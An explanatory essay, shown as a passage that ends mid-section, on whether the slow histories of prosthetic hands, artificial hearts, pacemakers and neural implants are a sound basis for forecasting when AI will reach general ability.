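# Forecasting the pace of AI progress from the history of slow-moving technologies

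## What it means to forecast AI from the history of other technologies

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People argue most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models mostly drafted this review, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Forecasters have no past case of AGI to learn from, so many turn to the history of other technologies. Artificial limbs, medical implants, electric power in factories and self-driving cars all disappointed people who expected them soon, and some observers conclude that AI will disappoint in the same way. Others think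 these are the wrong technologies to compare with AI.

The simplest argument that AI will take decades is an analogy with earlier devices meant to replace human abilities. Artificial hands and hearts took decades longer than their makers promised, and AI developers also want to replace a human ability, thinking.

Historians can check whether artificial hands and hearts were slow to develop, and few people would deny that AI developers are aiming at human abilities. But the argument also depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, that a technology aimed at a human ability will suffer the same delays as others with that aim. The pocket calculator also replaces a human ability, yet people don't cite it as a warning about AI. Even if the hands and hearts were as slow as their critics say, we could conclude nothing about AI unless the things that slowed them also slow software, or unless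 technologies of this sort run late so regularly that the cause hardly matters.

If the devices took longer than promised, we should lengthen the timelines that AI companies announce, but not necessarily to decades. Suppose the devices took three times as long as their makers announced, and an AI company predicts AGI in four years. The same correction gives twelve years, and a forecast of fifty would need a further reason.

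### Reference classes and the outside view

A kitchen renovation can illustrate the terms forecasters use for this kind of inference. A builder allows two weeks for pipes and wiring, three for cabinets and one for tiles, and so forecasts six weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast made from the details and causes of the case itself. A neighbour ignores the plans and asks twenty households on the street how long their kitchens took. The median was eleven weeks, and three households finished within six. The twenty kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster judges the new case to resemble. The neighbour's forecast of eleven weeks is an outside view, a forecast made from the reference class. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within the class. Here, the base rate of finishing within six weeks is three in twenty, or 15 per cent.

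The neighbour's method works well because it draws on twenty similar kitchens, all of them finished. With AI, it is hard to say which past technologies are similar enough to compare, and people dispute the choice.

People also use the term "outside view" for other ways of forecasting. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo traces the term to a source in which the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and looks at statistics for similar cases. He then lists other things he has heard people call an outside view: extending a trend line, deferring to experts, shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses, from memory of many conversations, that only about a fifth of the uses he meets involve a reference class at all. He lists Ajeya Cotra's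 2020 model, which forecasts when AI will have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution (transformative AI), under both "outside view" and "inside view", because some people call it one and some the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the model as an inside view, since it rests on an explicit model of how computation leads to AI, and contrasts it with Tom Davidson's forecast from reference classes.

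Reference class forecasting has a good reputation, and Kokotajlo objects that people use the label "outside view" to claim that reputation for methods that haven't earned it. Someone had told him that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb in AI ability around the arrival of AGI), only outside-view considerations can help in understanding one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to count. Sarma and colleagues similarly call historical analogies "of limited value" for an unprecedented event. This is a fair warning, but analogies can still help with an unprecedented event, depending on how close the nearest cases are. The first artificial heart had no precedent either, and a forecaster in the 1960s would still have benefited from asking how other implants had performed.

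### Capability, reliability and adoption

The claim that a technology "took forty years" can refer to its capability, reliability, or adoption. Capability is what a technology can do under test conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does so in ordinary use. Adoption, which many writers call diffusion, is how widely people use it.

Work on a hypothetical laundry-folding machine starts in 1980. In 1984 a prototype folds a shirt on a well-lit bench while its inventors stand by. By 2002 a commercial model can fold whatever comes out of an ordinary household's dryer, including socks and fitted sheets, and jams no more than once a month. By 2020 half of all households own one. The machine took four years to exist, twenty-two to become dependable and forty to become common. Someone who uses the forty-year figure to forecast when an AI system will first manage some task overstates the relevant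 interval tenfold. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An investor who saw the prototype in 1984 and expected the machine in every home by 1990 would have been more than thirty years too early.

Sarma and colleagues make a closely related division for AGI. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Their scheme has no separate stage for reliability, which is a real gap for medical devices. A heart pump that keeps a patient alive for a week in a hospital has shown a capability, but not enough reliability for the patient to go home with it.

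Even among forecasts of capability, small changes in the target can shift the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the RAND review, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. The two targets sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. A historical delay of thirty years could therefore seem large or small next to an AI timeline, depending on which target the timeline uses.

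### Three uses of history

People in this debate most often use history by comparing AI to a single technology, such as electricity, the printing press or the atom bomb. Matthijs Maas reviewed such comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), he collected 55 and sorted them into five categories. Most don't specify which property of the old technology carries over to AI. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) calls these loose comparisons "gestalt analogies", since they convey only that something big is happening. A comparison to the printing press, for example, could refer to how widely texts spread, how the old authorities on knowledge lost their position, or how fast the culture changed. The paper argues for "diagnostic" analogies, which name the property. It is about culture and governance rather than dates,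 but forecasters who compare AI to a technology such as the artificial hand should also be able to say in what respect the two are alike.

A statistical base rate depends less on any one case than on the whole collection. The forecaster sets a rule for what belongs in the class, finds every case that meets it, and counts the outcomes. The class has to include quick successes and abandoned projects as well as famous disappointments, or the count will only reflect how the cases were selected. Done properly, this gives a probability without requiring a theory of why things ran late. Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the likeness weak. Five stories about slow devices, chosen because they were slow, are analogies in this sense, even if together they cover many decades.

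Forecasters can also use history to identify why a technology was slow, then check whether the same cause applies to AI. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. They add that software can reach users almost instantly over the internet, and that capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. Whether this weakens the precedent depends on what caused the delay. If it was the installation of heavy equipment, most of the delay wouldn't apply to AI, but if managers needed time to reorganise work around the new tool, AI may be delayed almost as long.

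Knowing what caused a past outcome can be useful even when the comparison with AI fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that compares AI with nuclear technology, lists the differences that the writers concede: AI is software rather than a physical technology, it is advancing at an unprecedented speed, and private firms rather than states lead its development. The review counts it as a finding when such a difference shows that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI. Similarly, establishing that artificial hands developed slowly for a reason that has no counterpart in software would show that their history is no reason to lengthen AI timelines.

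It helps to know how an argument uses history, because an objection to one use may not weaken another. The objection that hands are hardware and AI is software is a serious reply to a causal lesson about motors and batteries, but it does little against a base rate drawn from a hundred ambitious projects, forty of them software.

In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage complained that people on all sides of the AI debate relied on implicit models of progress, seldom specified in enough detail for anyone to test the assumptions or extrapolate from them. The forecasting research he reviewed had found that quantitative technology forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. For AI in particular, predictions based on models had generally done better than those based on intuition. A bare analogy about the distant future is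 qualitative, long-term and based on intuition, all of which were associated with worse forecasts.

### Brooks, aeroplanes and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is unusually open about how he came to pick an analogy. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, he reports that in surveys about human-level AI he usually gives a date ten or twenty times further off than the next most pessimistic respondent, and he then justifies this with a comparison to flight. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people into the air. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI, corresponds to the engine light and strong enough for powered flight. Aeroplanes went on to transform war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to do as much. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching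 the Moon, which a century of better aeroplanes would never have achieved because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles.

Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to escaping a planet's gravity. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be able to. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have known whether Earth was small enough for chemical rockets to put people into orbit. Brooks argues that nobody now knows how deep the "gravity well" around human-level intelligence is.

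Near the start, Brooks admits, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The analogy therefore illustrates his beliefs but adds no evidence for them. His conclusion has to rest on whatever reasons he had before he thought of aeroplanes. He may still be right, and the analogy may express the sound judgement of someone who has spent decades building robots.

The gravity well comparison also weakens Brooks's own conclusion. If nobody can tell how hard the problem is, he can't tell that it is hard enough to keep human-level intelligence out of reach "for a long, long time". The flight comparison doesn't provide a way to estimate how long it will take. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. If deep learning around 2010 was the equivalent of the Wrights' engine, the same interval would put human-level AI in the 2070s, but Brooks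 sensibly doesn't make that calculation.

Other writers have drawn quite different lessons from aeroplanes. *Artificial intelligence simulation not synthesis*, an article in Skeptic magazine, criticises AI advocates for constantly citing the Wright brothers, who flew without copying birds, to argue that engineers can build human-level AI without understanding the brain. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the comparison to argue against long timelines. It argues that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do nearly as well, so the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. In another essay, Brooks points out that aeroplanes fly faster and further than anything birdlike could, but a person still cannot take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. He concludes that AI researchers may still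 have much to learn from how people think.

These writers could all agree on every fact about aviation, but a forecast also depends on which technology AI is compared to. A reader who commented under Brooks's Moon essay called the comparison good, but said it lacked the useful steps on the way to human-level AI and suggested that chemistry might serve better. People once thought that organic molecules needed a vital force. Chemists then learned to make them step by step and produced useful things along the way, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon. Each partial success in AI counts as progress towards the goal if AI develops as chemistry did, but may count for nothing if the Moon comparison is right.

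### Limbs and implants in the AI debate

Explicit arguments from artificial limbs or implants to a date for AI seem to be rare. These devices more often appear as examples in arguments about something else. Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, reprinted part of an account by Britt H. Young, who was born without a left forearm and has worn a series of advanced prosthetic hands. The extract describes the gap between what designers dream of and what wearers get, and gives no date for AI. Brooks cites human-level manipulation to cast doubt on humanoid robots, arguing that a machine must be as good with its hands as people are to take over their existing jobs. That claim is about robots in workplaces, so it would not be affected if an AI system that never touches anything reached AGI on some definitions.

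Broader arguments for late AGI tend to use failed predictions about AI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites failed predictions about self-driving cars (from 1958 and 2016), medical diagnosis and neurological simulation. It also cites experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible shortly before others achieved them, so its examples are reasons to doubt confident forecasts in either direction. None of them involves a prosthetic limb or implant. There therefore seems to be no published version of the argument from prosthetics that specifies a list of devices, counts the delays and derives a date, so evaluating the argument has to start with the records of the devices themselves.

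## Artificial limbs and artificial hearts

### The prosthetic hand

According to *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026), engineers have used the electrical signals of muscles to control artificial hands since 1948, and a research institute in Moscow began producing such hands commercially in 1957. A tensed muscle produces a small voltage, which an electrode on the skin can detect. With a standard "myoelectric" hand, one electrode lies over the muscles that bend the wrist and another over those that straighten it. The wearer tenses the bending muscles to close the hand and the straightening muscles to open it. The thumb and two fingers move together, so the hand has only one grip.

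Multi-grip hands, which went on sale in about 2008, have five jointed fingers that can pinch, point or hold a key. But most wearers still control them with the same two electrodes, and have to change grips with a code, such as a double pulse. Kerver, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The multi-grip and standard myoelectric hand prosthesis compared*, tested whether the extra grips help. Fourteen people who owned multi-grip hands did tasks such as moving clothespins and wooden blocks, once with their multi-grip hand and once with a standard one they had worn at home for a week. They were slower with the multi-grip hand on one clothespin task, and the researchers found no other difference in function. In questionnaires, which 19 regular users of standard hands also filled in, the multi-grip hand scored better for holding or shaking hands. The standard hand scored better for noise, grip force,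 sturdiness, dressing and the effort of controlling it.

The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit, and moving blocks across a box hardly requires a second grip. Fricano and colleagues also cite evidence that over six months or more, people with multi-grip hands report greater satisfaction and less difficulty with everyday activities. Still, a one-grip hand that people had worn for a week did about as well as a far more complex one they were used to.

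Britt Young goes further in "The Bionic-Hand Arms Race" (IEEE Spectrum, 2022). In passages that Mind Matters reprinted, she writes that much simpler and cheaper devices do many tasks equally well, and that wearers rarely grasp anything with the sophisticated hands. In video clips she describes, experienced users brace an object against the body with the prosthesis and use the other hand for the task. Many spend several extra seconds turning the wrist and lining up a grip. The person who seemed to manage best hung a spray bottle on a hook while wiping a kitchen counter.

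Many people give up their prostheses altogether, though published rates vary widely. Fricano and colleagues cite average rejection rates among adults of 26 per cent for body-powered devices, which the wearer operates by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and 23 per cent for electric ones. Among children the rates were 45 and 35 per cent. *Functional performance and patient satisfaction comparison*, a case report on a 3D-printed arm, gives a rate of up to 52 per cent. The rates differ partly because some combine children with adults, or count people who reject one device together with people who wear no prosthesis.

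A 2022 survey by Salminger and colleagues is more useful for forecasting, because it compared people from before and after a decade of new technology. Toda (2026) reports in *Beyond the Device* that 44 per cent of the respondents, who had all lost part of an arm through injury, had rejected their prosthesis. The rate did not differ significantly between people who lost the limb before 2006 and those who lost it later. However, the survey grouped people by the date of amputation, and someone injured in 1995 may well have worn a hand made in 2015, so the comparison probably understates any effect of better devices. A large improvement should still have lowered the overall rate.

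Toda, a rehabilitation doctor, thinks the main obstacle is now the care around the device. The few respondents who had received no training had all stopped using their prosthesis, and many health systems fund the device but rarely the training. A new user who struggles with the prosthesis soon finds it quicker to do things one-handed. Toda offers only a hypothesis about why clinicians neglect training, and there were too few untrained respondents to settle it. If he is right, better engineering alone will do little to raise adoption.

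It is hard to say how late the prosthetic hand is, because few people predicted a date for it. Much of the popular expectation came from a television series, which can't be scored as a forecast. *The Six Million Dollar Man* introduced viewers to bionic limbs in the 1970s, and *Bionic Arms* (2021), a blog post, calls the idea "100 or more years premature".

In 2006 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Revolutionizing Prosthetics, which had two projects. One, Revolutionizing Prosthetics 2009, was named for its deadline and aimed to build an arm controlled by the wearer's nerves, with nearly natural movement and touch. The other led to the DEKA arm, a powered arm from the inventor Dean Kamen's company, which US regulators cleared for sale in 2014.

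Seventeen years after the deadline, Fricano and colleagues report that many systems for restoring touch remain experimental and often require surgery, complex hardware or long calibration. In one of the best results, a patient with an amputation above the elbow could bend and straighten all five fingers of an artificial arm separately after surgeons implanted electrodes and anchored the arm to the bone. But outside the laboratory, sweat, a shifted electrode or a tired muscle can change the signal so much that the hand no longer responds correctly.

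Wolf Schweitzer, who lost an arm and writes the blog swisswuff.ch, wants a prosthesis that misreads his commands no more than about three times in 10,000 and needs no more than one or two repairs a year. He says he predicted in about 2008 that body-powered hooks would remain the only arm worth wearing for decades, and in December 2024 he wrote that the prediction still held. He was judging his own forecast by his own needs, but those needs concern reliability, which demonstrations of new hands seldom measure. Nearly seventy years after electric hands entered commercial production, they are still not reliable enough for him.

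### The artificial heart

In 1963 prominent researchers told Congress that they could develop an artificial heart if they had more money, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*. A federal programme began the next year with $581,000. *The Artificial Heart* (Lubeck and Bunker, 1982), a study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that heart researchers such as the surgeon Michael DeBakey thought a successful device might take as little as three years and no more than ten.

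By early 1965, a five-year plan for the artificial heart allowed one year to assess the state of the art, one to design and test the system, two to develop prototypes, and one to test the resulting model and set standards for mass production. Lubeck and Bunker report considerable optimism that the device would be treating serious heart disease by 1970. According to the reference list in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Background Paper #2*, the plan comes from Senate testimony and the 1970 date from a 1966 Washington Post article, so the plan is the better forecast to score.

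Officials asked for $40 million for the programme for the fiscal years 1965 to 1968. Lubeck and Bunker list contracts worth about $21 million for those years, roughly half the request, though this excludes research grants. By 1979 federal spending had passed $180 million, and Lubeck and Bunker still called a fully implantable heart "a distant goal".

Some experts had doubted the plan from the start. James Shannon, director of the National Institutes of Health, which was funding the work, wrote in 1966 that replacing the whole heart was not yet feasible and that concentrating money on it would hold back other treatments. A forecaster who asked only the people building the heart would have missed his view.

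*Science News Letter* was also optimistic, reporting in October 1965 that an artificial heart could be pumping inside a human chest within five years. A device with a plastic shell had just kept a calf alive for nearly 24 hours. Science News later marked the forecast as a miss, on the grounds that nobody implanted an artificial heart until 1982. But taken literally, the forecast was correct. According to the Institute of Medicine's chronology, the surgeon Denton Cooley gave a patient an artificial heart in 1969 to keep him alive until a donor heart arrived. It worked for 64 hours, and the patient died 32 hours after the transplant.

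In 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah performed the first artificial heart implant meant to be permanent. They gave the Jarvik-7 to Barney Clark, a 61-year-old retired dentist, and connected him to a 400-pound air compressor. He lived for 112 days. Four more patients received the device in the next three years. Doctors then used it mainly as a bridge to transplantation. By April 1989, 92 patients had received one for this purpose, of whom 63 got a donor heart and 35 survived.

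In 1988 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) announced that it would stop funding the complete artificial heart. Its director said that pumps to assist a patient's own heart were nearly ready for human tests, and that he couldn't afford both. Two senators pressed the institute to restore the money, and it did. An expert panel for the NHLBI later recorded that clinical trials were expected in the first decade of the 2000s under two contracts awarded in 1996. This forecast was about right, since surgeons implanted the AbioCor, an artificial heart that received power through the skin without tubes or wires piercing it, in 2001.

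The first temporary artificial heart came four years after the 1965 plan, the first permanent one came after seventeen years, and the first without a tube through the skin came after thirty-six. The plan was supposed to end with standards for mass production, but sixty years later artificial hearts are still rare. Adjusting AI companies' forecasts for the artificial heart's delay could mean multiplying them by less than one or by more than ten, depending on the milestone.

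Recent artificial hearts are smaller and let some patients go home. Science News reported in about 2015 that regulators had approved two devices, both too large for many young or petite people. It also reported that an experimental heart nearly 30 per cent smaller than the most common one had kept a woman alive for three weeks before a transplant. In November 2024 surgeons in Sydney implanted a titanium heart made by BiVACOR, which pumps blood with a magnetically suspended rotor. The patient left hospital with it and received a donor heart after more than 100 days. Clark survived about as long but never went home. The Sydney patient's heart was still connected to its power supply by a cable through the skin.

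### What caused the delays

The table shows which causes of these delays also affect AI. It separates software-only AI from robots, which share some of the physical problems of a prosthesis.

| Cause of delay | Device most affected | Applies to software? | Applies to robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable power | Heart | No | Partly |
| Attachment to the body | Both | No | No |
| Materials that blood and tissue tolerate | Heart | No | No, though parts wear out |
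| Small market | Hand | No, for general-purpose AI | Depends on the robot |
| Cost of failure | Heart | Depends on the task | Yes, near people |
| Slow testing | Heart | Much less | Yes |
| Missing basic knowledge | Heart | Disputed | Disputed |

The heart programme spent more of its contract money on power than on anything else, $42 million of the $134 million awarded between 1964 and 1979. In the 1960s many engineers favoured plutonium as the power source. A single heart would have needed about 50 grams, at $1,000 a gram, and Lubeck and Bunker listed kidnapping among the dangers to the patient. The supply of electricity may limit how many AI models companies can run, but the servers can stand next to a power station. A walking robot has to carry its battery, but unlike a heart it can stop to recharge.

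In short-term use, patients with artificial hearts had medical complications far more often than mechanical failures. The Institute of Medicine's *Total Artificial Hearts* (1991) reports that of 186 patients with temporary artificial hearts, about 1 per cent had a mechanical failure, while 28 per cent had bleeding and further surgery, 21 per cent had infections, and 13 per cent had complications from blood clots. Tubes through the skin let in infection, and clots formed where blood touched artificial surfaces. The lining had to flex more than once a second for ten years, or over 300 million times, without cracking or provoking a reaction in the blood. In 1991 manufacturers were still using a polyurethane from the 1960s. Software has no equivalent problems, and robots don't have to work in contact with blood.

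The prosthetic hand has a different problem. The wearer has only two muscle signals to direct five fingers, so adding fingers helps little until the wearer has a better way to control them. A robot avoids this problem because its computer can command each joint separately, but it still needs a sense of touch and the skill to use it. Dexterous robots struggle to tie shoelaces, according to Hackaday, a website for engineers. The prosthetic hand is therefore a reason for some caution in forecasting robots that do household work, but not in forecasting AI that writes software.

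A small market slowed the development of artificial hands more than that of artificial hearts. Fricano and colleagues put the number of Americans with a major upper-limb amputation at 41,000 in 2005. Agredano reports in *When Will Mind-Controlled Prosthetics Reach Consumers?* that the small number of customers makes prosthetic arms less attractive to investors than treatments for cancer or heart disease, and that researchers struggle to pay for the large trials regulators require. Lubeck and Bunker estimated that 33,600 people a year in the United States would be candidates for an artificial heart, which could cost the government $1 billion to $3 billion annually. The artificial heart was late despite this large potential market and generous public funding, so heavy investment in AI doesn't by itself rule out a similar delay.

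The harm a failure does depends on what people use a device for. Someone whose prosthetic hand drops a cup can sweep up the pieces, but a patient whose artificial heart stops will die, so a heart that works 99 days in 100 is useless. The harm from AI errors varies as widely. An error in a draft letter takes a minute to correct, whereas an error in prescribing a drug or controlling a power grid could kill people. The history of the artificial heart is therefore a better guide to when hospitals will let AI systems work unsupervised than to when those systems will first be able to do the work.

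High stakes also make testing slow. Engineers have to run a pump for two years to find out whether it lasts two years. *Total Artificial Hearts* describes such a test, in which 12 assist pumps ran unattended on a bench. The pumps moved salt water instead of blood, and the test left out the implantable power source, so the most important questions were still open after two years. A software company can run thousands of trials overnight and correct the program the next morning. This difference favours software more clearly than any other on the list, although some failures will show up only in real use, as happened with prosthetic hands that worked well in the laboratory.

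The heart programme's planners also believed they already had the necessary science. Their advisers saw the remaining problems as mostly engineering, so the planners copied the methods of the space programme. Separate teams worked on power, controls and materials, and planned to assemble the parts later. But as Lubeck and Bunker point out, nobody yet knew how to make a suitable lining or power source. The planners were in effect forecasting by analogy with the Moon landings, and the analogy failed because rocket engineers already understood the basic physics of their task.

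This cause could apply to AI if human-level intelligence needs different principles from today's methods, as Brooks's comparison with the Moon implies. The history of the artificial heart shows that a detailed plan with a large budget is weak evidence that the underlying science is ready, but we can't use it to determine whether AI needs those different principles.

### Two slow cases and a faster one

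Artificial limbs and artificial hearts were chosen because they progressed slowly, so they can't provide a base rate, and there is no agreed way to measure how much either has improved. *Development and validation of the coffee task* (2024) reports that there is no common test for comparing multi-grip hands, and the biomedical engineer Emily Graczyk told Agredano that laboratories working on limbs connected to nerves each use different measures. For hearts, the number of days a patient survives depends on how ill the patient was and whether a donor heart became available. Without a consistent measure, nobody can calculate a rate of improvement for these devices and compare it with one for AI.

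The cardiac pacemaker, from the same period and branch of medicine, has a much more encouraging history. It sends small electrical pulses to a heart whose own rhythm has failed. Surgeons in Sweden implanted the first fully internal one in 1959, and American surgeons followed in 1960. An appendix by the physician Thomas Preston to Lubeck and Bunker's study compares patients before and after the device existed. Half of those with heart block and fainting fits died within a year without a pacemaker, while 70 to 80 per cent of similar patients with one were alive after two years. Nobody ran a properly controlled trial, but the benefit was large enough that doctors adopted the device widely in the 1960s.

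Early pacemakers were nonetheless very unreliable. Manufacturers predicted from a battery's capacity and rate of discharge that it would last five years. The table gives the time by which half the devices' batteries had run out, excluding other kinds of failure.

| Year of implant | Typical battery life |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 6 to 12 months |
| 1965 | 12 months |
| 1970 | 24 months |
| 1975 | 42 months |
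| 1979 | 10 years (estimated) |

Wires also broke, and body fluids leaked in. In the first three years of pacing, a complete system lasted about six months on average, and some patients had more than 15 operations within three to five years. Lithium batteries arrived in the mid-1970s and fulfilled the five-year promise about fifteen years late. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from 1975 would have expected about six years of battery life by 1979, compared with the estimated ten.

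Patients accepted all this because the alternative was often death, and because the pacemaker had a much easier job than an artificial heart. It only had to supply a signal while the patient's own heart pumped the blood. The heart programme took a similar course in the 1970s, when it shifted its emphasis from replacing the heart to assisting it. An AI system that helps with part of a job could likewise spread long before one that can do the whole job. It could spread even while it still fails often, provided people can correct its failures.

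## Implants that connect to nerves and the brain

A pacemaker sends the heart one simple signal. An implant that restores hearing or sight has to send many signals at once, each to the right nerve cells, and one that restores speech has to read many signals at once. These implants combine electrodes in living tissue with a computer program that translates between electrical signals and sounds, images or words. Engineers can rewrite the program quickly, but replacing the electrodes requires another operation. Forecasters can therefore use these implants to check whether software improves faster than hardware within a single device.

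### Cochlear implants

The cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, is about 35 millimetres long. One end responds to high pitches and the other to low ones, so the brain judges pitch partly by where along the tube a signal starts. A cochlear implant puts a row of electrodes inside the tube. A processor outside the body splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands, measures the changing loudness of each band, and sends pulses of matching strength to the electrode at that band's place along the tube.

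Many experts thought cochlear implants could never work. Clark (2013), in *The multichannel cochlear implant for severe-to-profound hearing loss*, recalls that when he began his research, a leading scientist had called speech perception through direct stimulation of the nerve "not feasible". Wilson (2019), in *The Remarkable Cochlear Implant and Possibilities for the Next Large Step Forward*, recalls experts stating categorically that such stimulation could not restore useful hearing. These experts made the opposite mistake from the forecasters of the artificial heart, who were too optimistic.

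Two researchers in Paris, André Djourno and Charles Eyriès, first produced sensations of sound in a deaf person this way in 1957. William House, a surgeon in Los Angeles, performed his first implant operation in 1961, and his team had a wearable device by 1972. It made people aware of the sounds around them and helped with lip-reading, but Wilson notes that they could understand any speech by hearing alone only in rare cases. According to Henkel's *Milestones in Development of Cochlear Implant Technology* (2015), US regulators approved House's single-electrode implant in 1984 and one with several electrodes in 1985.

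Adding electrodes created a new problem because the current from each one spreads a centimetre or more along the cochlea. When neighbouring electrodes fire together, their electric fields add up and blur the signal. In 1989 Wilson had the idea of firing them in rapid sequence instead, a method known as continuous interleaved sampling.

To test it, his team recruited people who had used a four-electrode implant with an older program for at least a year. Wilson reports that all of them immediately did much better on speech tests with the new program, after no more than a few hours with it. Nothing inside their ears had changed, so this is the clearest evidence in the history of these implants that software alone can produce a large gain. The participants could presumably hear which program was running, which might have biased them a little, but their long practice with the old program should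 have favored it.

*Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (Zeng, 2022) reports that performance with one implant in quiet has been flat since the early 1990s, and that people with implants recognise an average of 70 to 80 per cent of sentences in quiet. Wilson compares a study from the mid-1990s with tests of patients who got their implants between 2011 and 2014. The two groups' scores on single-syllable words overlapped at every interval after surgery that both studies measured.

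A test that is too easy can produce a plateau like this even when outcomes are still improving. In *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults*, many people did so well on speech tests in quiet that those tests could hardly have registered further improvement. But scores haven't risen on the single-syllable tests either, and those are hard enough to leave every patient room to improve. *Multicenter Natural History Study and Long-Term Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Usher Syndrome*, which followed people with an inherited form of deafness and blindness, also found no significant difference in word recognition between those who had surgery in different decades.

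Carlyon and Goehring (2021), in *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century*, count more than 15,000 articles on cochlear implants since 2000 but report no step change in how the devices work. They mention a scientist who remarked, half-jokingly, that after so many reported improvements of 5 per cent, patients ought to be scoring above 100. The clearest gains came from reducing noise before the signal reaches the electrodes. Directional microphones let listeners follow half of what was said in noise 3.7 to 16 decibels louder than they could manage without them, provided the noise and the speaker were in different directions. Noise reduction based on machine learning gave an improvement of 1.4 to 6.4 decibels, though it worked less well on kinds of noise missing from its training data.

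The electrodes are the most likely reason for the plateau. Their currents overlap so widely that adding electrodes or improving the pulses gives the nerve little more information it can use. Zeng calls for redesigning the part that stimulates the nerve. By 2021 researchers had tried two alternatives in animals, but neither had reached patients. One used electrodes that penetrate the nerve itself, and the other shone light on genetically modified nerve cells.

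A forecaster in 1992 who extrapolated the jump in scores from interleaved pulses would have been badly wrong about the next thirty years, but optimism about adoption would have been more justified. The single-electrode implant had several hundred users in 1984, and by 2022 a million people had a cochlear implant. Most of that growth came after scores had levelled off, as doctors began to offer implants to babies and people with some remaining hearing, and to implant both ears.

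### Retinal implants

Progress in artificial sight has been slower. The Argus II, a grid of 60 electrodes on the surface of the retina, received US approval in 2013, and its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sharpest vision recorded with the Argus II was equivalent to about 20/1260. A person with 20/1260 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that a normally sighted person can make out at 1,260 feet. The electrodes were far apart, and they stimulated nerve fibres passing through from other parts of the retina, which distorted the picture.

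PRIMA, a newer implant, is a chip 2 millimetres square with 378 light-sensitive pixels. Surgeons slide it under the retina where the patient's light-sensing cells have died. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, a pocket computer processes the images, and the glasses project them onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into a small current that stimulates the surviving cells above it, so the implant needs no wires or battery.

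Holz and colleagues tested PRIMA in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, a common disease of old age. After a year, 26 of the 32 people they could examine were able to read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery. The success rate is 68 per cent if the six missing participants are counted as failures. The average gain was 25.5 letters when participants chose whether to wear the glasses. Nineteen people had a total of 26 serious complications, most of which cleared up within two months.

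Some of this gain came from magnification, since participants could zoom in up to 12 times during the tests. Ordinary magnifying aids for poor sight give an average gain of about 12 letters, so PRIMA's advantage over a good magnifier would probably be smaller than 25 letters. A questionnaire on daily life showed no change, although the researchers doubt that it was sensitive enough for people who see so little.

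Without zoom or image processing, participants' vision averaged 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by pixels a tenth of a millimetre wide. With the processing switched on, they could read print as small as 20/42. Tenfold magnification is enough to account for that difference, but it fits only a tenth of the scene's width on the chip at once. To see a whole page sharply, patients would need smaller pixels or more chips.

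Without the zoom, average vision with PRIMA is about three times as sharp as the best vision with the Argus II, and the two devices are about twelve years apart. They treat different diseases, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how fast the hardware improved.

### Reading speech from the brain

Speech implants work in the other direction. Some people with paralysis can no longer speak intelligibly, but the area of the brain that controls the mouth and throat is still active when they try. A brain-computer interface picks up this activity with electrodes. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports a test of one such system. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimates which speech sound the patient is attempting. Language models then turn the estimates into likely words, and a synthetic version of the patient's old voice reads out each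 finished sentence.

The main trials have each had a single participant for speech:

| Trial | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface electrodes, 2021 | 128 | 15 | 25.6% | 50 |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| Talking avatar, 2023 | 253 | 78 | 25% | About 1,000 |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |

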